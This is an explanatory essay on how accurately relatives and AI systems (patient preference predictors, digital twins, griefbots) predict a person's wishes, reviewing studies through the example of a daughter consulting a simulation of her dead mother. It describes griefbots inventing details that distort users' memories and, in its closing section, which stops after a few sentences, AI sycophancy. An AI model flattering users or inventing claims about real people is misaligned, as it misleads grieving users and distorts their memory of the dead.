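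Accuracy also depends on the scenario. In *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?*, Wendler, who co-wrote the 2006 review, says the difficult scenarios are those that radically change the patient's mental state. People are then unsure what they would want themselves, so their relatives have less of a settled preference to predict. This can't be the whole explanation, because the older spouses made fewer errors about cognitive impairment than about pain. *Family decision making at end of life* found that relatives were more accurate in extreme scenarios. Perhaps relatives predict best when nearly everyone would choose the same thing, as in the Swiss survey, and worst when people are divided.

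Accuracy may also depend on who is predicting. In one study of 202 pairs listed by Clayton and colleagues, spouses were more accurate than adult children, and families with little conflict were more accurate than others. In another, wives were somewhat more accurate than husbands (74% against 69%). Maya's father might therefore know better than Maya what Ruth wanted, at least on medical matters. A family meeting may not improve accuracy. In *Surrogate decision making*, Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014) tested 64 families and found that shared decisions were about as accurate as those of a single surrogate.

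### Patients who change their minds

A relative who remembers exactly what a patient wanted last year can still be wrong today if the patient's preferences have changed. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found that more than 70% of preferences stayed the same over time in 17 of the 24 studies that reported this figure. Seriously ill patients' preferences were generally more stable than those of older people without a serious illness, and people who refused a treatment were more likely to keep the same preference than people who wanted it.

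The 71% is the share of studies that passed a threshold, and the 70% is the threshold itself, so neither is the average share of preferences that are stable. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) says some research indicates that "only 70%" of preferences are stable, which may be a simplified version of the same finding.

A newer review seems to contradict the older one. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, examined 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. The way the review counted changes may explain much of the disagreement. It classed a patient as unstable after a single change, and used the highest estimate of change when a study gave several. A patient who wavered once in seven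 interviews would count as unstable, though six of her answers were the same. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed their minds was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional interview.

Even so, the changes often accompanied shifts in patients' health or mood, or a poor understanding of how ill they were, so the variation was not just random. Murali and colleagues also mention a study in which researchers asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with how they felt.

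People sometimes change their answers, which limits how well anyone can predict them. Suppose Ruth, asked the same question a month apart, would give the same answer 80% of the time. A daughter who used the first answer to predict the second would be wrong 20% of the time. An AI with a complete copy of the first conversation would do no better unless something else in the record showed that Ruth was likely to change her mind.

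### Whether written wishes and conversation help

Patients can write down what they want in an advance directive. Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, tested whether this helps surrogates predict a patient's choices. Their randomised trial included 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and their chosen surrogates, 62% of them spouses and 29% children. Surrogates in the control group predicted the patient's choices about four treatments in nine illnesses without any help. The other surrogates first read a directive that the patient had filled in, which covered either specific scenarios or the patient's values. For each type of directive, about half the pairs also discussed what the patient had written. Smucker and colleagues probably studied the same people, so the two results are not fully independent.

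None of the four approaches significantly improved surrogates' accuracy for any illness or treatment. But when the patient had not completed a directive before the study, discussion made surrogates feel they understood the patient better and made the pairs feel more comfortable.

This result is discouraging for anyone who expects a longer record to solve the problem. The surrogates had a recent statement on the right subject, in the patient's own words or choices, and some could ask what it meant. Ruth's letters are older and mostly about other things. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* also found that people's life stories are a poor guide to their choices about dying.

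Other studies suggest that conversation helps more. In a 1998 study by Sulmasy, summarised by Clayton and colleagues, surrogates in 300 pairs were right 66% of the time on average. The odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if the patient had spoken in detail about end-of-life care. For a surrogate who would otherwise have been right 60% of the time, that would mean about 74%. But families who talk in detail may differ in other ways from those who don't, a problem Ditto's trial avoided by assigning pairs at random. On the other hand, one discussion arranged by researchers may be a poor substitute for years of talking. *Effectiveness of Dyadic Advance Care Planning*, a review of programmes that prepare patients and relatives together, concludes only that they "may improve" agreement between the two.

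People may not even agree on what they have discussed. In one study that Clayton and colleagues list, 350 pairs of patients and surrogates agreed only about 75% of the time on whether they had taken various steps to plan future care. Maya might sincerely remember a conversation about the care home that Ruth would have remembered differently, or not at all.

Conversation seems to increase confidence more reliably than accuracy. In the study by Batteux and colleagues, people who had discussed the end of life with their partner felt they knew the partner's wishes better, but were no more likely to make the choice they had predicted the partner would make. The Swiss respondents who felt they knew their partner's wishes well did tend to be more accurate. But more than 80% felt that way, and on average they matched their partner's exact answer on only about 5 of 11 questions about what mattered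 at the end of life.

### How much of this applies to Ruth

These studies could check relatives' predictions against the patients' own answers because the patients were still alive. Ruth can't be asked, so if Maya and a chatbot disagree about the ashes, there may be no letter or witness to show which of them is right. The patients were also choosing in imagined situations, so even a perfect score would not prove that a relative could predict what the patient would do when the time came.

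The studies also gave people a short list of answers, while Maya's question about the ashes is open, and the right answer is easier to miss when there are more possibilities. The Swiss survey used a four-point scale for its 11 questions. When Meier and colleagues reduced the scale to "important" and "not important", the average score rose from about 5 to 8.6. Similarly, Maya may be right that Ruth would have wanted somewhere by the sea but wrong about which beach.

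Clayton and colleagues describe research from Hong Kong in which relatives predicted whether an older person would want residential care, a question similar to the one about the care home. The relatives were right 79.5% of the time when the older person had no cognitive impairment and 62.5% of the time when the person did. They were predicting older people's wishes about their own care, so the figures apply best to Maya's guesses about her father's wishes. The figures don't measure how well she could predict Ruth's opinion of where he should live.

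Relatives may be better at recognising what someone values than at judging how much it matters to them. In a study of 267 people with cognitive impairment and their surrogates, also listed by Clayton and colleagues, surrogates generally knew which values were important but underestimated the importance of 16 out of 24. Surrogates in another study underestimated how much patients cared about not being a burden. If Maya makes the same mistake, she may remember that her mother hated being a nuisance but underestimate how much this would have affected her mother's advice.

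None of the studies asked patients what they would want a grown child to do with her own life, so the 68% figure doesn't estimate how often Maya would be right about the job. She might do better, because she saw Ruth react to jobs, moves and boyfriends for twenty years, whereas few children have watched a parent decide about a ventilator. Or she might do worse, because she has more to gain from believing that her mother would have agreed with her.

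We still need a baseline to judge the chatbot against, even though nobody has counted what mothers generally say about jobs abroad. If most mothers would tell a daughter to go and be happy, a chatbot that says this will often be right, and Maya may find it very like her mother, Ruth. But we could tell that it had captured something particular about Ruth only if it was right where she would have disagreed with most other mothers.

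## How accurately AI predicts one person's choices

Medical researchers first tried to predict a patient's choice from the choices of similar people. Newer proposals use the patient's own words and past behaviour, which should help most when the patient was unlike other people. Several experiments have tested whether and how much this personal data improves predictions.

### From similar patients to one patient

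The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting patients' choices with a statistical model called a patient preference predictor. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) explains how it would work. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public what treatment they would want if they had various illnesses, and record facts such as their age, gender and insurance status. A program would then find which facts correlate with which choices. When a patient could no longer decide, doctors would enter her details and her condition, and the program would return the choice she would most likely have made, with a level of confidence.

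One example is S, a married woman of 26 whose brain is badly injured when her heart stops. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The predictor might find that most young women with her background would refuse tube feeding. If S was an exception, the prediction would be wrong, and her family could not tell from the output.

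Critics also objected that a prediction from group statistics doesn't respect the patient as an individual. In response, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised patient preference predictor (P4), a language model that could learn from the patient's emails, social media posts, medical records and purchases. While she was still well, she could add to this data by answering questions about hypothetical illnesses or playing a game that made her choose between things she valued. Once she could no longer decide, her relatives could add what they knew about her. Developers could give her medical records more weight than her purchases by training the model on them more times.

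The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want and how she would want the decision made, for instance how much her family should be involved. It would also estimate how certain she was and how strongly she felt. In S's case, it might predict from her writing that she would want feeding to continue, even if most women like her would not. Earp and colleagues argue that with enough personal data, the prediction could be right even if S resembled nobody else.

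Ruth can't answer questions or play games any more. Maya could give a P4 only her mother's messages and letters and the family's memories.

Neither kind of predictor has reached hospitals. In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) report that 18 years after the original proposal, nobody was using one in clinical care. They blame the design more than the technology. They think developers have tried to copy an advance directive, so the predictors produce a few general preferences without accounting for how quickly a particular ward has to decide and who takes part in the decision.

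### Tests on medical choices

Starke and colleagues built the first working patient preference predictor to use machine learning, according to the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used the kind of data found in medical records, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. They trained each model on four-fifths of the people and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every fifth had served as the test group.

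All three models predicted people's answers better than their partners did, and the best model was right 70.6% of the time. Always guessing "yes" would have been right about 64% of the time, because most people in the survey wanted resuscitation. Meier and colleagues found that 63.3% of people in couples did, and *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* reports 65.2% for respondents aged 58 and over. The best model therefore probably gained only five to seven percentage points from all the information it had about the person.

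The models' lead over partners may also be smaller than it looks. Among the couples, 27.3% guessed their partner's wish about resuscitation wrongly, and others said they had no idea. If Starke and colleagues counted "no idea" as a mistake, the models did better partly because they always give an answer.

A model can predict someone's answer correctly and still reproduce a choice that the person would have changed after a short talk with a doctor. Only 9.3% of the older Swiss respondents knew that a 70-year-old whose heart stops outside hospital is very unlikely to survive until discharge, and those who knew were about 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation.

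*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes these results as an early success for something like a P4, but notes that Starke's team did not use a fine-tuned language model. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the choices of 50 synthetic patients, whose answers they had generated from those of real people with a history of cancer. Each question offered two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on health, and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 more and was right about 70% of the time.

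With five examples, GPT-4 was right 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. With ten it reached 64%, and more examples added little. It did better when the two treatments differed more obviously. The patients in this experiment had much the same preferences, so GPT-4 was mostly learning what the average patient wanted.

The same group then used a more varied set of 605 synthetic patients in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, presented at a conference in 2026. Each patient had chosen six times between two donor kidneys, which differed in how long they would work well, how long they would work poorly, and how long the patient would have to wait. When GPT-4 predicted one of a patient's six choices, it was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one of the others, 78.2% after seeing three and 80.0% after seeing all five.

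These are the best results so far for predicting medical choices from a person's other choices, but GPT-4 reached most of this accuracy after a single example. The next four examples added only 4.5 points, and the margins of error for one example and five overlap slightly. Nearly everybody would prefer a kidney that works for longer and comes sooner, so GPT-4 could often have been right without learning much about the patient. A statistical model also produced the synthetic patients' choices, so unlike real patients, they never misread a question or changed their minds because of a bad night.

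NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system, built by researchers in Singapore, that learns a person's values by asking them directly. It presents medical scenarios and learns how the person weighs a long life against comfort, independence and not burdening others. It then suggests a treatment in a new scenario and shows which values led to the suggestion. In an early version, participants and the system agreed 86.7% of the time. This doesn't necessarily mean the system predicted their choices, because someone who sees a well-explained suggestion before deciding may simply accept it.

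The Singapore system can collect the exact information it needs through questions, but only while the person is alive, so Maya can't use it to find out about Ruth.

### Digital twins outside medicine

The largest tests of personal prediction use digital twins, which are language models given data about one living person and asked to answer as that person would. These tests have little to do with medicine. Park and colleagues made a twin for each of 1,052 people, using transcripts of two-hour interviews about their lives and opinions. The twins answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and the researchers compared the twins' answers with those of the people they represented.

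People often quote the result as 85% accuracy, but the twins did not give the same answer as the person 85% of the time. Park and colleagues also asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later, and then divided one kind of agreement by another:

relative accuracy = how well the twin matches the person ÷ how well the person matches their own earlier answers

Dividing a twin's accuracy by the participants' own consistency is reasonable, since nobody should expect a twin to be more consistent than the person it imitates. But the result is higher than the share of answers the twin gets right. If participants repeated 80% of their answers, a twin with a relative accuracy of 85% would match them only 68% of the time. In a similar test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), twins had an ordinary accuracy of 72% and a relative accuracy of 88%.

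The AI's 85% can't be compared directly with the 68% for relatives. The 85% is the AI's accuracy divided by how consistent people were in their own answers, while the 68% is a plain count of correct predictions that nobody has adjusted for patients' consistency. Earp and colleagues explain the AI measure correctly, but then suggest that "something like 85% accuracy" in medicine would be much better than most surrogates achieve. That would be true if it meant predicting 85% of answers correctly. A fair comparison would adjust both figures or neither.

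Peng and colleagues have further doubts about the interview study because its data are not public, so outsiders can't tell how closely the interviews covered the topics in the test. If someone spends ten minutes of an interview talking about immigration, it is fairly easy to predict their answer to a survey question about immigration.

They therefore ran a larger test with a public dataset. The volunteers had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and spending. The researchers made a twin of each person by putting all of that person's answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1. Then 1,784 of the volunteers took part in 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from hiring by algorithm to sharing news online, and the researchers compared each person's answers with the twin's on 164 measures.

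The researchers scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin was off by one step out of a possible six and scored 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' and people's answers to each question, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. A correlation of 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no relationship.

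| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629 for accuracy because, on a short scale, even a bad guess is rarely very far from the person's real answer. GPT-4.1 scored considerably higher without any information about the person. Giving it 14 facts, such as age, religion and income, helped a little more, but adding the answers to hundreds of questions made no significant difference.

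The correlation improved with the extra data, although 0.197 is still weak. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people of similar background rate how little control they feel over their lives, and one answers 2 and the other 4. Twins with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both. Twins with the full data might answer 3 and 5. The full-data twins correctly show which person feels less in control, but each answer is still off by one point.

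Ranking people correctly may be enough for a social scientist who wants to know which customers are most likely to buy something, but Maya needs to know what her mother, Ruth, would have said. A twin could correctly show that Ruth was more cautious than most women her age and still be wrong about whether she would have told Maya to go.

Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across one person's answers to many questions, which is an easier test. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that children should be safe than that taxes should rise, so a set of typical answers will correlate with almost anybody's. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across many people's answers to one question, where predicting the typical answer for everyone doesn't help.

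Changing the model made little difference, which suggests that general ability was not the main obstacle. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the survey data. None had a higher correlation than plain GPT-4.1 on its most predictable setting, which reached 0.232. Much stronger models have appeared since and may do better, but being better at mathematics doesn't give a model more information about Ruth.

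### Why an average score can hide a poor likeness

Digital twins' answers tend to vary less than real people's, and did so in 154 of the 164 measures. Full personal data moved a twin's answers away from the model's usual ones, but on average they were still closer to the answers of a model with no personal data than to those of the person the twin was supposed to imitate.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, examined how this affects people with unusual personalities. They used Facebook posts by 125 people to have GPT-4 and three smaller models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. They then compared the models' scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with those from a similar questionnaire the people had completed themselves. The scores cover five broad traits, including openness, which roughly means curiosity and a liking for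 new ideas.

GPT-4 predicted openness much more accurately for very open people than for less open ones. Its average error was about 0.2 points for the quarter of people with the highest real scores and about 1.1 points for the quarter with the lowest. Across everyone, the average error was 0.50 points, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. But the Facebook users were mostly very open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model that assumed everybody was fairly open would look accurate on average.

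The researchers also ran the models without any posts. GPT-4's average error on openness rose only from 0.50 to 0.58, and Gemma, a smaller model, had a slightly lower error without the posts (0.47) than with them (0.49). The posts improved some predictions, such as GPT-4's for agreeableness, but not consistently. Di Cursi and colleagues conclude that a low average error does not show that a model has used anything specific to the person.

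A model that predicts everyone is close to average would be most wrong about unusual people. Suppose mothers were scored from 1 to 5 on how much they would mind a daughter moving abroad, and most scored about 3. A model that gave everyone a 3 would have a small average error. But if Ruth was a 5, the model would be off by two points, which could be the difference between "go" and "please don't". Researchers who looked only at the average error would miss this.

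Maya would also have trouble noticing, because an ordinary answer always sounds plausible. Earp and colleagues hope that a patient would not need to resemble anyone else. A future P4 may make this possible, but the evidence from existing digital twins does not support it.

The twins' errors in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* were also systematic. Twins trusted other people more than the humans did, were more relaxed about targeted advertising, and knew much more about fees and surcharges. They were less accurate when people tended to give answers that would make them look good. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, and moderate religious attendance. A simulated Ruth might therefore be more trusting of strangers and know more about fees than the real Ruth did, which would make the simulation a poor guide to what she would have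 decided.

One result in the personality study is more encouraging. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's personality scores instead of their posts, its questionnaire answers matched those scores better than the other models' answers did, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So part of the difficulty may be working out what someone was like from their everyday writing. If Maya tells a chatbot that her mother was anxious and hated change, the reply may be consistently anxious, but whether it resembles Ruth depends on whether Maya is right about her.

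### Is a personalised predictor either unnecessary or unhelpful?

Better models might fix some of these errors, but *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) raises an objection that would still apply. If a patient's record contains evidence of what she wanted, the family should read that evidence, and the P4 is unnecessary. If it doesn't, the P4 can only rely on what people in general want, and is unhelpful.

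In Marchegiani's example, Alice is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. A month earlier, she had told a close friend in a long conversation that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 might correctly predict that she wouldn't want life support. But her family would learn more from the conversation itself, because it shows that the remark was recent and serious. A fine-tuned model loses much of this context, since a joke and a considered statement are processed as similar strings of words in training.

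If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the P4 still produces an answer, perhaps in her own style, and her family can't tell that it isn't based on her views.

In the most realistic case, Alice left conflicting evidence. For most of her life she belonged to a church that taught that withdrawing life support was a sin, and she often said the same. Recently she had begun to doubt this, but she told only one friend because she feared her family's reaction. Marchegiani argues that a P4 would probably repeat the older view because it appears more often in the data.

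She proposes a search tool instead of a P4. It would find relevant statements and show them word for word, with the date, the source and a link to the original. It would also sort them into statements for and against a treatment, and leave the decision to the family and doctors. Maya would see Ruth's text about going mad in a care home, who Ruth sent it to and what they had been talking about, without a chatbot turning it into advice about her father.

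This is a better tool for many purposes, and the argument against predicting from an empty record is strong. But a record often contains many weak clues and no statement about the decision itself, and the choice between "evidence" and "no evidence" leaves this case out. Ruth said nothing about this job, but she turned one down at thirty, regretted it, and later enjoyed having Maya nearby. Someone has to combine these facts. In the kidney experiment, GPT-4 predicted a new choice from earlier choices that didn't state the answer, and it did somewhat better with five earlier choices than with one. The improvement was small, but any improvement is hard to explain if Marchegiani's argument is right.

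A family may also misinterpret the evidence. In the trial by Ditto and colleagues, relatives who read a patient's own directive were no better at predicting the patient's choices than those who did not. The search tool's results also include interpretation. In Marchegiani's sample output, registering as an organ donor counts as a sign that Alice may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, although many organ donors would want every chance to live. Because the tool shows messages in full, it could also reveal an affair or a friend's secrets to a family that had asked only about a ventilator.

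Earp and colleagues published their replies to critics a month before Marchegiani's paper appeared, so they don't answer it directly, but they do discuss the related worry that a P4 would repeat the most common view in its original training data instead of the patient's own. They consider this a technical problem, because developers can choose how strongly the personal data changes the model, and they want to test it by experiment. That is a fair reply, given that nobody has finished building a P4. But adjusting the model can't recover a preference that the data don't reflect, so Marchegiani's objection still holds in those cases.

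The two approaches could also work together. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that explains its prediction by citing an email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. Someone could then check whether the email exists and read the rest of it. Maya could do the same with a letter her chatbot cited, but if it cited nothing, she would have good reason to treat its answer as a guess about mothers in general.

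### Does a prediction respect a person's reasons?

Some critics think that even an accurate prediction would not be enough to respect a patient's autonomy. Starke, who later built the Swiss predictor, and Ralf Jox argued that respecting autonomy requires understanding the reasons for the patient's preferences, which takes long personal acquaintance. A language model might predict her choice correctly without understanding those reasons.

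Earp and colleagues doubt that understanding a patient's reasons is necessary. Suppose a grandfather wants no treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery. His family can respect that wish without knowing why he holds it. In their 2024 paper, they also accuse critics of a double standard. If a daughter accurately repeats what her father told her last week, nobody complains that she can't explain why he wanted it. Many patients can't explain their own preferences either. And if knowing a patient personally usually gave relatives access to the patient's reasoning, they should predict the patient's choices better than they do.

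The reply is persuasive when somebody has to make a decision and only needs to know what the person wanted, as with Ruth's ashes. If Maya could be confident that her mother preferred the beach to the churchyard, she wouldn't need to know why. It is much less persuasive for the decision about the job, because predicting only that Ruth would have said "stay" leaves out the reasons that would make her advice useful.

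A language model can also give reasons for its predictions, and Earp and colleagues think people could assess these like any other reasons. But a reason the model writes after making a prediction may not be what produced the prediction. Even if Maya confirms that a reason is true, she can't check whether Ruth would have cared about it more than about her daughter's career.

Another group of critics wanted certainty that a decision would match the patient's preferences. That standard is too high because, as Earp and colleagues point out, no relative could offer such certainty, and sometimes not even the patient could. In 2024, Earp and colleagues thought a P4 would be useful even if it were only somewhat more accurate than relatives. Critics replied that it would have to be clearly more accurate to justify the cost and the loss of privacy, particularly if doctors used it to challenge what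 a family said. Earp and colleagues now concede that the case for a P4 is strongest if it is much more accurate than relatives, though they think an equally accurate one could still help patients who have no relatives, or relieve families who find the responsibility hard to bear.

They also concede that a P4 should predict the choice that best fits a patient's values rather than the one she would actually make, a view close to Phillips and Wendler's. But all the experiments above count a prediction as correct when it matches the answer a person gave, so a P4 that did what its inventors want would sometimes be marked wrong for it.

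### Predictions about people who have died

None of these studies tested predictions about people who had died. They used living volunteers, or synthetic patients whose choices came from living people's answers. Most also used data gathered for the purpose, such as a long interview or hundreds of survey questions.

Ruth left nothing like that. Her texts and letters most resemble the Facebook posts in these experiments, which people wrote for their friends, not to help anyone predict their choices. The posts averaged about 870 words per person, while Ruth left several years of messages. But when Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models more of a person's posts, the errors did not steadily shrink.

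## How the user's account and wishes shape the simulation

In the experiments with digital twins, researchers gathered the same kind of record for every participant, but Maya has to put her mother's record together herself. She chooses what to tell the AI about Ruth and decides whether its replies sound right, and she may badly want a particular answer. She can gradually turn the simulation into someone Ruth would not have recognised, without Ruth there to object.

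### Choosing what to tell the AI

The mourners whom Li and Lan interviewed thought carefully about what to tell the AI. One woman wrote a timeline of how she and her boyfriend met and fell in love. A man supplied phrases his friend had used all the time. Another woman described her grandmother's warm moments, youthful regrets and illnesses, but left out anything that might shame the family.

She had a good reason, since her grandmother might have wanted those things kept private. But embarrassing facts can matter a lot to a decision. Suppose Ruth once refused to speak to her sister for two years after the sister emigrated. That would be better evidence of how Ruth might have reacted to Maya's move than affectionate birthday messages, but a loyal daughter would probably leave it out.

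*Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* reports the philosopher Michael Cholbi's view that people who grieve always seek to remember only some aspects of the dead. Cholbi also thinks that photographs, videos and letters convey more vividly who someone was than an avatar can. A letter also preserves what Maya forgets. If she finds it again in ten years, the awkward paragraph will still be there, whereas a simulation made from her description lacks whatever she left out.

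A simulation can also seem more accurate than it is because it repeats what the user put in. Nieto McAvoy (2025) describes in *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?* how she and her fellow researchers talked to digital versions of themselves and got their own exact phrasing back. They knew where the phrases came from, but Maya might see one of her mother's expressions in a reply about the job and trust the advice more because of it, even though she typed the expression in herself a week earlier.

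### Filling the gaps and correcting the reply

Where the record has gaps, the user's needs can influence what the AI invents to fill them. One of Li and Lan's interviewees felt guilty for thinking, while her grandmother was suffering, that death might be better for her. She talked to the simulated grandmother and felt forgiven. Although she knew it wasn't real, it made her feel much better. Her grandmother may never have known about those thoughts, so the record is unlikely to have contained any forgiveness for them.

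Users often intervened when a reply felt wrong. A woman who thought her simulated father sounded unlike himself told it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." More often, people gently interrupted the conversation. One man excused his simulated uncle's mistakes, reasoning that his uncle had been old and that it was normal for him to forget things.

Correcting a simulation can make it more accurate when the user knows how the person talked, as the daughter did. But she also said she would gradually forget her father's stubborn and stern side because she didn't want him to become like that. If the simulation had been stern with her, she could have rejected an accurate reply. When Maya thinks "Mum would never say that," she may have noticed a real mistake or read something true that she doesn't want to hear, and it could be hard for her to tell which.

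A user corrects the simulation against her own memory. In *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, one participant said that an AI very different from their memories of a loved one would seem ridiculous. The user is therefore likely to leave a mistake uncorrected if it fits her memories or improves on them. This is especially likely if users care more about emotional fit than perfect accuracy, as a small study described in *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) suggests.

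Mistakes can also be useful. Li and Lan found that answers that were illogical or contradicted users' memories could break their immersion and make them rethink the boundary between the simulation and the person. Each correction removes a reminder of that boundary. After twenty corrections, Maya may have a chatbot that almost never sounds wrong to her. She could take this as proof that it resembles Ruth, although her corrections have mostly trained it to give answers she will accept.

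A user's corrections can affect later conversations. *Conversational AI and the Temporal Ecology of Self-Reflection* explains that some chatbots carry selected information from earlier conversations into later ones, including summaries and biographical details, sometimes without the user deliberately retrieving it. If Maya objects that her mother "was never that negative," the software might save a note that Ruth was a positive person. That note could affect the reply when Maya asks about her father's care months later, and it might not show that it came from her objection to an unwelcome answer.

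### How the simulation can change what the user remembers

Li and Lan think users' memories change in stages. At first, the conversations strengthen the memories users have entered, because the replies keep returning to them. One woman said her memories of her grandmother had been vague when she tried to recall them alone, and that chatting with the AI had deepened them. Then users idealize the dead person, playing down bad traits and dwelling on good ones. Later, users tell the simulation about their present lives, and its replies create new "memories" that can blur with real ones.

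In the reply about the scarf, the granddaughter had refused to wear it and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. She would have been there if this had happened, yet she couldn't tell whether the simulation had invented the story or she had forgotten it. Maya would be even less able to judge if a simulated Ruth mentioned a private regret from before Maya was born.

These interviews show that some users notice their memories blurring, but not how common this is. Li and Lan didn't test anyone's memory before and after using a chatbot, and people whose memories had changed without their noticing couldn't have reported the change. They also recruited mostly online, which may have attracted people who were already comfortable with the technology. Most participants said the conversations brought them relief, and Li and Lan don't conclude that griefbots are harmful in themselves.

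The Oxford philosopher Helena Ward calls this kind of damage "mnemonic distortion" in *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion*, published in *Philosophy & Technology* in November 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026), which quotes the paper, she defines it as a harm to what we know. False material generated by a simulation enters our memory of the dead person, so part of our idea of them comes from the software. At worst, the false material replaces what we remembered.

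Ward blames what she calls boundary conflation. One reply may contain something Ruth wrote, something that plausibly follows from it, and something the model made up, all in the same voice. Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well. You recognize many of the details as correct, so you believe the new ones too, even though some are invented and not marked as such. She adds that grief can impair thinking, and that people tend to overestimate language models' accuracy and to treat a source that responds as more capable than one that doesn't.

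Some users say they want closeness from a griefbot, not information. Ward argues that this doesn't protect them, because the software produces new claims regardless. Someone who asks a simulated father about today's news forms a belief about what he would have thought. Maya could therefore form a false belief about Ruth's view of the job during a conversation she started only because she missed Ruth.

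*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) shows that a chatbot can create false memories, though in a very different setting. Two hundred people watched a video of a crime. Some then answered questions from a chatbot that used a language model, others answered questions from a scripted chatbot or a survey, and the rest were in a control group. Five of the questions were misleading. The language model produced more than three times as many immediate false memories as the control condition, and 1.7 times as many as the survey. It misled people in 36.4% of their responses. A week later, people who had used the language model had as many of these false memories as before, and were still more confident in them than the control group was in theirs.

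In that experiment, the researchers planted the errors deliberately, and the witnesses had no attachment to the people in the video. A griefbot doesn't follow a script of misleading questions, but its user may care far more about the person it simulates and may talk to it for months. Chan and colleagues could count the mistakes by checking them against the video, but there is no complete record of Ruth's life to check against. *Synthetic Human Memories*, a 2025 paper by several of the same researchers, reports that AI-edited images and videos can also implant false memories, which matters for services that animate old photographs.

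### What is different about an AI's distortions

People misremember the dead even without software. In Scientific American's *How Well Can We Remember Someone's Life after They Die?*, a memory scientist writes that she doesn't trust her memories of her own life and sees no reason to trust her memories of a dead loved one more, however desperately she wants to. Ward accepts that memory is always partly a reconstruction, and that imagining a parent's reaction or hearing a brother's version of a story can change what we remember.

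She claims that a simulation carries a distinctive risk of distortion because the user didn't write the new material and can't easily check it. The brother's story complicates this view, since Maya wouldn't have written that either. But a brother may have been present, and Maya can ask him how he knows. If she asks the software, which was never there, it can generate another plausible detail.

A simulation also differs from imagination in that people can keep it, copy it, change it and return to it, as *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated* points out. An imagined Ruth may say something different every time Maya thinks of her, but a saved reply stays on Maya's phone, and she might show it to her father as though it were a message from his wife.

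Ward perhaps understates how much users contribute. Li and Lan's interviewees supplied the descriptions, corrected the replies and imagined whatever was missing, so the result was partly their own work. Their involvement may make a false detail harder to notice. An invented detail about Ruth that follows from Maya's own description would sound to her like something she had always known, whereas one made up by a stranger would sound strange.

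Ward also says that the risk depends on design and that these systems won't always distort memory. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* explains that HereAfter only retrieves what a person recorded in life, and StoryFile does the same with video. Such a service can still mislead by choosing an unsuitable clip, but it doesn't invent new statements. It also can't answer a question that nobody asked the person before they died, such as whether Maya should take a job that didn't exist when Ruth was alive.

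The worst effect for Maya may come the next time she consults a simulation, because the first one may have altered her memory of her mother, which was the best check on its accuracy. Suppose a simulated Ruth wrote that she had always felt trapped in her home town, and Maya gradually came to remember her mother saying so. A year later, Maya describes Ruth to a different chatbot and includes the remark. The second chatbot cannot know that the first one invented it, so it treats the remark as a daughter's first-hand memory, and its answer will seem to confirm what the first one wrote.

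### When an AI tells users what they want to hear

A user's wishes can distort the reply even when the record stays the same, because of sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers train many language models to do what the user intends, which can cause problems when the reply affects someone else.

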